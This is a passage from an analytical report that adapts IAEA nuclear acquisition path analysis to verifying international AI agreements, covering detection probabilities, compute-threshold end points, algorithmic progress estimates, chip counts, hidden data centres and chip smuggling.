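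People had considered it impossible to estimate β for undeclared activities, because a clandestine facility could be anywhere in the country, evidence of an undeclared import could be anywhere in the world, and analysts do not know which signs would give a particular site away. Listner and colleagues reply that without an estimate the IAEA cannot justify how it divides its budget between declared and hidden sites. They offer four ways to estimate β as a starting point for discussion.

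**Analogy with declared facilities.** Inspectors who use every available measure at a declared facility can reach a detection probability of 90 per cent (a β of 10 per cent). The analogy method assumes that they would also reach 90 per cent for undeclared facilities by using every measure available there, such as a full search of open sources. With half the measures, the detection probability would fall to 45 per cent. The method is easy to use, but the group concedes that it is practically impossible to validate.

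Analysts could use Bayes' theorem to estimate the probability that a state has a hidden plant. They would start with a prior, the probability before they look at the evidence, then update it as indicators turn up and raise an alarm if it passed a threshold. Running every combination of evidence through this rule would show how often it misses a real plant. The Physical Model gives some of the inputs, because it describes how likely an indicator is to appear if the activity exists.

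The difficulty is that the result depends heavily on the prior, the probability of a hidden plant assumed before looking at the evidence. Suppose that an indicator appears in 80 per cent of countries with a hidden plant and 10 per cent of those without one, and that analysts raise an alarm when the probability of a plant reaches 50 per cent. With a prior of 1 per cent, finding the indicator raises the probability only to about 7 per cent, so analysts never raise an alarm and β, the chance of missing a hidden plant, is 100 per cent. With a prior of 20 per cent, finding it raises the probability to 67 per cent, and β is 20 per cent. The group notes that treating states equally would mean giving them all the same prior, which hardly reflects reality. *Evaluating Nuclear Fuel Cycles with Incomplete Knowledge* proposes a narrower use of the theorem, for hidden facilities that might show up in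 an analysis of the material accounts.

**Counting past cases.** The IAEA could estimate β by dividing the number of violations that inspectors missed by the number of all violations. The group points out that there have been few violations. The estimate would also leave out any missed violation that nobody has discovered by other means. If inspectors caught three violations and are known to have missed one, the estimate is 25 per cent, but one more undiscovered violation would make the true figure 40 per cent.

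**Errors in the agency's own analysis.** Finding a hidden plant takes five stages of work: planning, collecting information, processing it, analysing it and passing on the results. If a failure at any stage means missing the plant, and the failures are independent, then β, the probability of missing it, is 1 minus the product of the five success rates. With a 10 per cent failure rate at each stage, β is 41 per cent, about four times the figure from the analogy method. The agency could use this approach to find where its analysis is weakest, but the group admits that the five failure rates are difficult to estimate.

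*Standardizing Acquisition Path Analysis*, a Livermore study, scores an undeclared facility's "detection susceptibility" instead of estimating an explicit probability. It combines this score with an assessment of whether the state could build and run the facility. A score implies less precision than a probability, but it cannot go directly into the deterrence condition, which needs a value for *p*.

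The results depend heavily on this estimate. The Jülich group reran the game for the invented state with different probabilities of detecting clandestine activities, because earlier studies had shown how much these probabilities mattered. They would be even harder to estimate for AI, because there are no past violations of an AI treaty to count.

### Time estimates and expert grades

Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015) say in *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* that the automatic procedure gives comprehensive and non-discriminatory results. The software applies the same rules to every state, but experts assign the grades it uses.

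The weakest of these inputs is the time a path would take. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed proposed methods and historical evidence and found that time estimates can be "fraught with uncertainty and subject to bias".

The uncertainty depends on the kind of step. According to Renda and colleagues, diversion and misuse are easier to estimate because the facility already exists and limits what the state can do in a short time. For a clandestine plant, the state can choose the site, process, number of workers and budget, and each choice changes the schedule. Their example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons. By speeding up steps and doing several at once, it completed work that would have taken nearly two decades in peacetime in less than half that time.

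Published sources disagree about how difficult some paths are. Renda and colleagues compare one claim that every enrichment method needs sophisticated technology in large, expensive facilities with another that a country with little industry and no experience could make uranium for weapons in a small centrifuge plant. An analyst who relied on the first claim would give clandestine enrichment a 3 for difficulty, and one who relied on the second might give it a 1.

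Project-management methods, which add up the time for each task, do not solve the problem. Renda and colleagues cite a study that found these methods' predictions of when known states would build a first weapon tended to be wrong, because political motives and institutional obstacles often mattered more than engineering. They also cite research suggesting that American intelligence analysts have underestimated foreign programmes by as much as five years. The IAEA uses the same five-year period to decide whether a path is plausible, so a plant that analysts place just outside the limit may already exist.

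Such errors matter less in the Jülich ranking, which keeps clandestine edges for every state. In the invented state, a path of length 5.0 ranked around 40th and needed a detection probability of 81 per cent. If experts had graded one of its steps one point higher, its length would have been 5.33, like the paths ranked around 60th, but the required detection probability would have fallen only to 80 per cent. The order of the paths is therefore sensitive to small grading errors, but the detection targets are fairly stable as long as *b* stays at 1/9.

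Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) conclude that assessments of technical capability and completion time may be less objective than their supporters suggest. They propose four changes: a sounder basis for deciding what is technically plausible, a formal way to account for each process's inherent difficulty, an assessment of the uncertainty in the information collected, and guidance on factors that affect timing but that current methods omit. These changes would make it easier to see whether two paths really differ or whether the difference is smaller than the error, though they would not produce a single correct number. For example, a Jülich grade could be given as a range, and analysts could check which paths change rank within it.

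Kim and colleagues call replacing human judgement with algorithms contentious and say the question needs evidence. In *Capabilities of the Acquisition Path Analysis Tool (APAT)*, Miller, Schaffer and colleagues (2018) describe a prototype built at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States that leaves more to the analyst. Like the Jülich software, APAT draws the Physical Model as a network and ranks a state's paths. The Jülich software then calculates the best inspection strategy, while Miller and colleagues present APAT as a way for IAEA staff to bring together everything they know about a state and plan inspections. Pathfinder, the software the IAEA now uses, assigns targets to individual steps.

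An earlier Los Alamos study, *Prioritizing Acquisition Pathways in the State Level Concept* (2012), aimed to rank paths by a state's capabilities and "assumed proliferation strategies" while avoiding subjective judgements about the state. These aims are hard to combine because assuming a government's strategy comes close to judging the government.

### Which routes states actually chose

The Jülich group has also tried its model on a real case, the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016) judged the model useful and suggested improvements. The trial shows that the model can work with data about a real country, but not whether a government would choose the paths it ranks highest.

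Path rankings can be roughly checked against history. In *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons*, Grape, Branger and colleagues (2025) studied why each of ten states that had pursued nuclear weapons chose enriched uranium, plutonium or both. Their findings show what a ranking model would have had to take into account, though they did not test one.

| State | Early route | Main reason |
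|---|---|---|
| United States | Both | Nobody knew which would work |
| Soviet Union | Both | Wanted to master the same technologies as the United States |
| South Africa | Uranium | Plans to sell enriched uranium |
| Sweden | Plutonium | Domestic uranium and experience with reactors |
| Israel | Plutonium | France supplied a reactor and a reprocessing plant |
| India | Plutonium | Plans for a civilian fuel cycle that used plutonium |
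| Pakistan | Plutonium, then mainly uranium | Stolen centrifuge designs |
| North Korea | Plutonium, then also uranium | Centrifuge technology from Pakistan |
| Iraq | Plutonium, then uranium | Israel bombed its reactor in 1981 |
| Iran | Both, then mainly uranium | Centrifuge technology from Pakistan |

A ranking based on difficulty, time and cost would probably have matched the route Sweden chose, since Sweden rejected enrichment as too demanding and expensive. It could also have matched the routes chosen by South Africa and India, where civilian plans had already made one route easier.

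It would have done worse for the states that changed course. In 1973 the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan stole centrifuge information from the Netherlands. Pakistan turned to enrichment, and Khan's network later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Grape and colleagues conclude that relations with other governments and smuggling networks influenced the choice of route far more than secrecy or the means of delivering the weapon. Domestic uranium resources affected the choice in only one of the ten states.

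The Jülich model can represent foreign help. If a state obtains a working centrifuge design, experts can lower the grades for difficulty and time, and the paths through clandestine enrichment move up the ranking. But they can do this only if they know about the transfer, and Khan's customers kept theirs secret. Grape and colleagues recommend watching trade in the specialised materials and equipment that centrifuges need, since the plants are hard to detect from a distance.

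States have also followed several routes at once, which the game does not allow for. The United States built both uranium and plutonium plants because either route might have failed. After losing its reactor, Iraq worked on electromagnetic separation, an old and slow way to enrich uranium, and also explored chemical enrichment, gaseous diffusion and centrifuges. In 1990, with these programmes still progressing slowly, its leaders ordered the diversion of highly enriched research fuel that was under IAEA safeguards.

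## What would count as the end point of an AI path?

Iraq tried several ways of making material for a bomb, and the IAEA would have considered any of these paths complete once Iraq had one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Treaty proposals for AI do not share an end point like this, and path analysis cannot start without one.

Analysts build a path by adding steps until it reaches the end point. The five-year test of plausibility and the amount inspectors have to check also depend on the end point. In the earlier example of a store with 100 containers, inspectors had to open 20 for a 90 per cent chance of catching a state that had emptied ten. If half a significant quantity were enough for a bomb, the state would need to empty only five, and inspectors would have to open 37 for the same chance.

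The AI capability that people most want a treaty to prevent may be useless as an end point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty against an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test for that ability, the draft limits things that inspectors can check, and treats unauthorised development beyond those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

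The table compares three end points that analysts could use instead.

| End point | What someone could measure | Who could measure it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run above a compute threshold | Number of chips, their speed and their running time | Inspectors at a declared data centre | Before and during training |
| A model that passes a capability test | Its results on agreed tasks | Evaluators with access to the model | At saved stages of training, or afterwards |
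| Possession of given weights | Whether a file matches a known model | Anyone who has both the file and a reference copy | After the state has the file |

### Compute thresholds

Compute is the easiest of these to measure. An inspector can calculate it before a run begins, in time to prevent the run, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. They would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict this in advance.

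Their draft sets three limits:

- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- It bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, a limit meant for models that exist before the treaty takes effect.
- It requires inspectors from the United States and China to approve any run above 10²² FLOP at the training site.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues put the ban slightly below that because they did not expect models of that size to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. They chose 10²² FLOP as the point where monitoring starts because hobbyists would not reach it by accident and models of that size had so far seemed harmless. Monitoring the runs in between would also let the treaty's technical staff see how fast algorithms were improving. They call all these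 numbers guesses that need further study.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals and finds numerical thresholds in four of them. Three of the four are Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Limits on computing speed |
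|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, licence above 10¹⁷ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, licence above 10¹⁸ |

The compute thresholds in the bans differ by a factor of 1,000, partly because nobody knows how much training a dangerous model would take. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. It is acceptable for a filter to catch many harmless models, because someone then examines each one. An end point has to be more accurate, since it represents the thing the state must not have.

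### Capability tests and weights

An end point defined by a capability test comes closer to the reason for having a treaty. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a test between rival states would require that the evaluators have the right model, that the process protect both sides' secrets, and that the test measure what it is supposed to measure. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, could help with the first two. It could confirm that the weights under test are the ones the developer uses. But Scher and Thiergart warned that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a capable state, and that the science of testing models was still at an early stage.

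Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may still have it, because the developer may have trained it to do badly or the evaluators may not have known how to get the best out of it. The result may also come late, and Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, a treaty has to control the running of the model as well as its training. Their draft lets the treaty's technical staff ask for copies of a model during training and pause the run if they find worrying abilities. This works only for declared runs, because the staff cannot test a model they do not know about.

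Possession of a specific set of model weights is the most exact end point, because a short digital fingerprint computed from a file shows whether it is identical to another file. But altering a single weight changes the fingerprint while leaving the model practically the same. A list of forbidden files would also cover only existing models, many of which are open-weight models that any state can download. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They consider it infeasible to stop people using the published ones, so their draft limits further training instead.

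Analysts use the end point to work out which combinations of steps would be enough to reach it. Inspectors do not need to be able to observe the end point itself. The IAEA, for example, looks for the steps a state would take before it has a significant quantity of nuclear material. For AI, the best end point is probably possession of a model that could pass an agreed capability test, whether or not anyone has tested it. This covers a model that a state trains, steals or improves. Analysts would then use a compute threshold to estimate how much training such a model takes, and would have to keep revising the estimate.

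### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and their estimates of its speed vary widely.

A 2024 study led by Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI found that, in models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by about 3x a year, counting only the first stage of training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) works backwards from the length of tasks that models can complete and estimates about 3.5x a year with post-training included, though its estimate of the effect of compute relies on only two families of models.

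Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score. They assume that the score depends on training compute in this way:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

*C* is the capability score, *F* the training compute, *k* the benefit of extra compute, and *b* the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family uses the same training recipe at different sizes, so differences in score within a family should come from compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

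The result depends heavily on *k*. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4x and the Llama 3.1 family 20x, but each family has only four models. The central estimate is 9x for the models with the best algorithms at any given time, rather than those with the highest scores.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American organisation where Scher works. It looks at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with less training compute than any earlier model. Averaging the trends with subjective weights gives about 60x a year, and the median is 16x. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, agreed in an online discussion that 3x is too low for this kind of progress. Some of the apparent gain may come from developers training later models to do well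 on the benchmarks.

| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | About 3x | First stage of training only |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | About 3.5x | Task length, with post-training |
| Ho and colleagues | About 6x (range 1x to 50x) | Most capable models |
| Ho and colleagues | About 9x (range 3x to 40x) | Models with the best algorithms |
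| MIRI | 16x to 60x | Catching up with existing models, with post-training |

The right figure for a treaty depends on the capability it forbids. If a model already has that capability, a state that wants it is catching up, and the higher estimates apply. If no model has it yet, estimates for the most capable models are a better guide.

Suppose a treaty sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because a dangerous model takes that much compute to train today. The table shows how low the threshold would have to be two years later to prevent the training of an equally capable model.

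| Annual fall | Threshold after two years | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 2.2 years |
| 10x | 10²³ FLOP | 73 days |
| 60x | 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2 days |

At the start, 16 H100s would have needed about 20 years. At 10x, a project that required a large data centre fits in a small room, where inspectors are much less likely to find it.

A treaty might slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from replacing an older network design with the transformer and from better balancing model size against the amount of training data. Both changes help more as training runs grow. If algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, a cap on compute should slow it. The evidence for this is partly extrapolated, and Scher and colleagues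 do not rely on it. Their draft also restricts research into better algorithms, since the transformer alone, by one estimate, cut the compute needed by 7.2x, about two years of normal progress.

### Post-training and running the model

A threshold for a single training run leaves out much of the compute that goes into a model's abilities. A state could stay under the threshold by improving an existing model or splitting the work into several runs. *Keep the Future Human* would prevent this by counting all the compute used over a model's history. For a fine-tuned model, one that has had further training, the total includes the original training, the further training and the preparation of its data. For a distilled model, it also includes the training of the larger model whose outputs it learned from.

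This is a sensible way to count, but it requires information that inspectors may not have. If a state distils a foreign company's model, only the company may know how much compute went into the original. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that researchers also disagree about whether thresholds should include compute used for post-training and for running the model.

Developers can also use more compute when a model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Two copies of the same weights can therefore perform very differently despite identical training compute. This is why *Keep the Future Human* adds a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Extra compute at run time has no close nuclear counterpart, because working longer with 8 kg of plutonium does not increase the amount.

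The definition of the end point has to specify the test conditions, including how much compute the model may use for each task. Otherwise a state could have a model that fails the test with little compute and passes with much more.

### Are significant quantities any better?

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that significant quantities are also rough figures. Some critics consider them up to eight times too high, but the IAEA still uses them to plan inspections, so an end point can be useful without being exact.

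A rough number can work if everyone accepts it, as the reply says, and a treaty could set its threshold low to allow for error, as Scher and colleagues do. But the error in the nuclear number stays about the same size from year to year. A compute threshold that was exactly right when the treaty was signed would be eight times too high after about 23 months if the compute needed fell by 3x a year, and after about 11 months if it fell by 10x.

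A significant quantity is an amount of the forbidden material itself, whereas FLOP measure the work that goes into a model, so they are more like the work that centrifuges do to enrich uranium. Physics fixes how much of that work it takes to make a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, but algorithmic progress keeps changing how much training it takes to reach a given ability.

Regular revision would limit the error. If the requirement fell tenfold a year, a threshold reviewed annually would be at most ten times too high, which is close to the largest error that critics allege for significant quantities. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China each have a veto there, so either could block the revision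 if it wanted a higher limit.

### The five-year horizon

The IAEA's five-year test would include almost every state if applied to AI. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 3x a year, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP in five years, or 30 days on 16 H100s. If it falls 10x a year, it would take 10²⁰ FLOP, or less than two hours on the same chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which any government could afford.

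Chips improve as well. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute a given sum can buy grows by about 1.5x a year and that spending on AI hardware has grown by about 2.5x a year. Combined with 3x from better algorithms, this gives roughly 10x a year in effective compute. The 10x includes growth in spending, so it is different from a 10x fall in the compute needed. A developer who never increased spending would still gain about 4.5x a year. At that rate, a developer who can use 10²² FLOP today could in five years match what 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP achieves now.

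A list of paths that is nearly the same for every state would not help inspectors decide where to go. It would also rest on a five-year forecast of algorithmic progress, and assuming 10x a year instead of 3x changes the result by a factor of about 400.

A shorter horizon of two years, the limit of the IAEA's "near term" category, would suit AI better. It would leave time for a state to build a data centre and train a model in it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. A two-year horizon might miss a state only beginning to develop its own chip industry, but analysts who repeated the assessment every year would see that path come within range. They would have to compare the state's capacity with the compute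 needed at the end of the two years, because a state that starts today needs only enough compute for the date when it finishes.

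## Which paths run through computing power?

To train a forbidden model, a state needs access to enough AI chips for long enough. The four types of step in the IAEA's method cover the ways it could get this access. It could remove chips from a declared site, use a declared data centre for an undeclared run, build a data centre in secret, or get computing power from abroad by smuggling in chips or renting time on chips in another country. A state could also spread one run over many small sites, but that is a way of arranging these steps rather than a new type.

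| Path | Nuclear type | What the state needs | Time before training can start | Main traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips removed from a declared site | Diversion | Declared chips and somewhere else to run them | Weeks or months to install them again | Gaps in the count at the declared site |
| Undeclared run in a declared data centre | Misuse | Chip time that inspectors do not account for | Almost none | Electricity use, computing records, staff |
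| Hidden data centre | Clandestine step | Chips, a building, power and cooling | Months to years | Construction, heat, electricity use, staff |
| Smuggled chips | Undeclared import | Money, suppliers and a hidden site | Depends on the shipments, and known schemes ran for a year or more | Sales, customs and payment records |
| Rented foreign computing | Undeclared import | Money and a provider abroad | Little, if the provider has chips free | Contracts, payments, the provider's records |
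| One run over many small sites | Any combination | Several sites and training methods that tolerate slow links | As for the sites themselves | Weaker at each site, but at more sites |

Some of these are only steps on a longer path. A hidden data centre needs chips that the state has diverted, smuggled or never declared, and the state must install diverted chips somewhere. Misuse and renting are shorter paths because the state does not have to hide a building.

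### How many chips there are, and where

Inspectors cannot tell that chips are missing unless they know how many there were. The best public count is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database. It measures chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many 8-bit operations per second. One Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100e.

Chipmakers had sold about 20.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI could assign 15.7 million of these, or 78 per cent, to particular companies. Chinese companies as a group owned another 1.12 million. Smaller known companies and unknown owners held the remaining 3.36 million.

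A treaty body could start with five companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

These figures are estimates from sales, and nobody inspected the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the owners database explains that Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, and that analysts estimate each customer's part. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. Its *Changelog* (2026) puts the error at around 1 million H100e, almost as much as the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which holds about 1.1 million. A treaty body could make much better estimates if it obtained the manufacturers' delivery records.

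Researchers can trace fewer chips to a particular building. In November 2025 Epoch AI knew of 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100e, roughly 15 per cent of the total. *Largest AI Data Center*, a later analysis of the same data, put the share at 26 per cent on 31 March 2026, or 5.2 million of the 20.2 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database put it at 45 per cent of deployed capacity by 6 November, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78 per cent.

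Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports or other databases, then uses satellite images and building permits to estimate its size. The 45 per cent therefore consists mostly of sites that nobody was trying to hide. Many of the world's other chips are in ordinary data centres too small to attract attention, so they are not necessarily secret either.

Counting AI chips will also get harder. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, so there would be far more chips to find if a treaty started a year later.

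### Chips removed from declared sites

The nuclear method transfers best to diversion. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and the chips are solid objects that inspectors can count and watch with cameras. In one respect this is easier than nuclear accounting, because the material in a conversion or reprocessing plant is often powder or liquid that inspectors have to weigh and sample.

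Random checks would work well against large removals. Suppose a declared site holds a million chips and the state takes 10,000 of them. Inspectors who check places at random need about 230 checks for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty. If the state takes 1,000 chips, they need about 2,300 checks, and if it takes 100, they need almost 23,000. The number of checks needed therefore depends on how few chips would be enough for a forbidden run, and algorithmic progress keeps reducing that number.

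The arithmetic assumes that inspectors will notice a missing chip, but an American case shows that they can be deceived. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the indictment says that one of them, a contractor, helped stage "dummy" servers in December 2025 for a US Commerce Department officer's inspection of equipment that had already gone to China. The contractor has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. Inspectors would have to test that a chip is genuine as well as present.

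Missing chips are also weaker evidence of wrongdoing than missing plutonium. Data centres replace failed chips and sell old ones, and hospitals, banks and universities may lawfully buy them. Separated plutonium has few lawful owners, so a missing kilogram is alarming wherever it has gone. Missing chips could be in a warehouse, so inspectors would need a rule for how many they may leave unexplained.

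### An undeclared run in a declared data centre

The fit is much worse for misuse. A state with a large declared data centre could train a forbidden model there without moving any chips, because the same hardware can do both licensed and forbidden training runs.

This is hard to catch by bookkeeping at the largest sites because they can perform so much computation. If Colossus 2 ran all year at half its top speed, it would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 0.03 per cent of that. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold for the bans proposed in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would use about 3 per cent.

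Scher and Thiergart propose a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors confirm that the register is correct, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Inspectors could confirm part of the register by rerunning some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult because no such data centre exists.

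Compute accounting could work for a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP if the register covered almost everything. At 10²⁵, the register would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent of the chip time at a site like Colossus 2. Normal operation is too irregular for that. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts typical average power use at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. For low thresholds, inspectors would therefore need to check what the chips are doing as they run, for example with monitoring devices, instead of adding up hours afterwards.

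Inspectors would mostly see lawful work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, and concludes that most of the world's AI compute is probably used for something other than frontier AI. Google and Meta, for example, use a lot of it to choose advertisements and recommend content. An inspector at a declared enrichment plant looks for one forbidden product among a few permitted ones, but a cloud data centre may run thousands of unrelated jobs for customers who expect privacy.

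A forbidden run on chips leaves less physical evidence than its nuclear equivalent. Irradiating secret targets in a declared reactor produces plutonium, which has to be somewhere, and may change the fuel in ways inspectors can measure. Chips are physically the same after a forbidden run as before it, so the evidence is in records, electricity meter readings and the memories of the people who did the work. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) discuss all three in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, but they think coarse energy measurements may detect only large violations.

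### Hidden data centres

The largest data centres are hard to hide. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that sites of about a gigawatt take from just over a year to 3.6 years to build. Analysts looking from above can distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Building workers, suppliers and power companies also know about the site.

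A hidden site can be much smaller than that. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, enough for 10,000 H100s. The figure comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to pick out data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, but those four had capacities of only 0.5 to 3.2 MW, so the test is weak evidence about sites of 5 or 8 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that the number rests on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to see more.

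Cooling gives a physical reason to expect a limit near there. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW site fits in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with several stands out. Smaller data centres use the same kinds of cooling unit as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

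The table combines these limits with the amount of training each size of site could do in 90 days, assuming, as Scher and colleagues do, that the chips run at half their top speed.

| Chips (H100e) | Power | Training in 90 days | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Hard to hide even with effort |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Mostly detectable if nobody is hiding it |
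| 1,000 | 1 MW | 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Resembles other commercial buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP | No distinctive exterior |

Whether satellites are useful depends on where the treaty sets its end point. If a forbidden model takes 10²⁷ FLOP, a site with 10,000 H100s would have to run for more than three years, and a state that wanted the model sooner would need a site large enough for satellites to spot. If it takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues propose a ban, 1,000 H100s could train it in 12 days at a site that satellites would probably miss. A low threshold also means searching many more buildings. By one 2023 estimate, roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW.

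Better chips make this worse because the satellite limit is a limit on electricity. At Colossus 2, each megawatt already supplies almost 1,200 H100e.

Other traces can fill some of the gap. Wasil and colleagues list infrared images, electricity records, customs and financial data, and whistleblowers. They consider infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat from chips is difficult to mask. Electricity records have a similar weakness to satellite images, because a steady 10 MW load could also come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. People are probably the best source of evidence about small sites, though small sites also employ fewer of them.

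*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if a state is actively hiding them. No public evidence supports applying the 90 per cent detection probability in the Jülich researchers' analogy method to an AI site of 1,000 chips.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should mainly track chips rather than buildings. If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would only have to search for chips made before the treaty began. The closest thing to a trial of this idea is the American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China.

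### Smuggled chips

The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, but large numbers have reached China without one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of around 140,000.

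Estimates of this kind have to extrapolate from known cases. Epoch AI's firmest evidence, from indictments and investigative journalism, accounts for nearly 300,000 H100e. Comparing this with the estimated total gives a rough non-detection probability, following the Jülich group's method of counting past cases. Investigators and journalists have missed about 55 per cent of the smuggled computing power if the median estimate is right, and about 80 per cent if the upper estimate is right. Even these figures overstate how well the controls work, because much of the detected computing power had already reached China.

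Inspectors could look for signs of chip smuggling, without having to catch a smuggler, by comparing customs records every month for every pair of countries. A shipment from Malaysia to China, for example, should appear in both countries' records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it is not proof, because customs offices do not always record the same goods in the same way.

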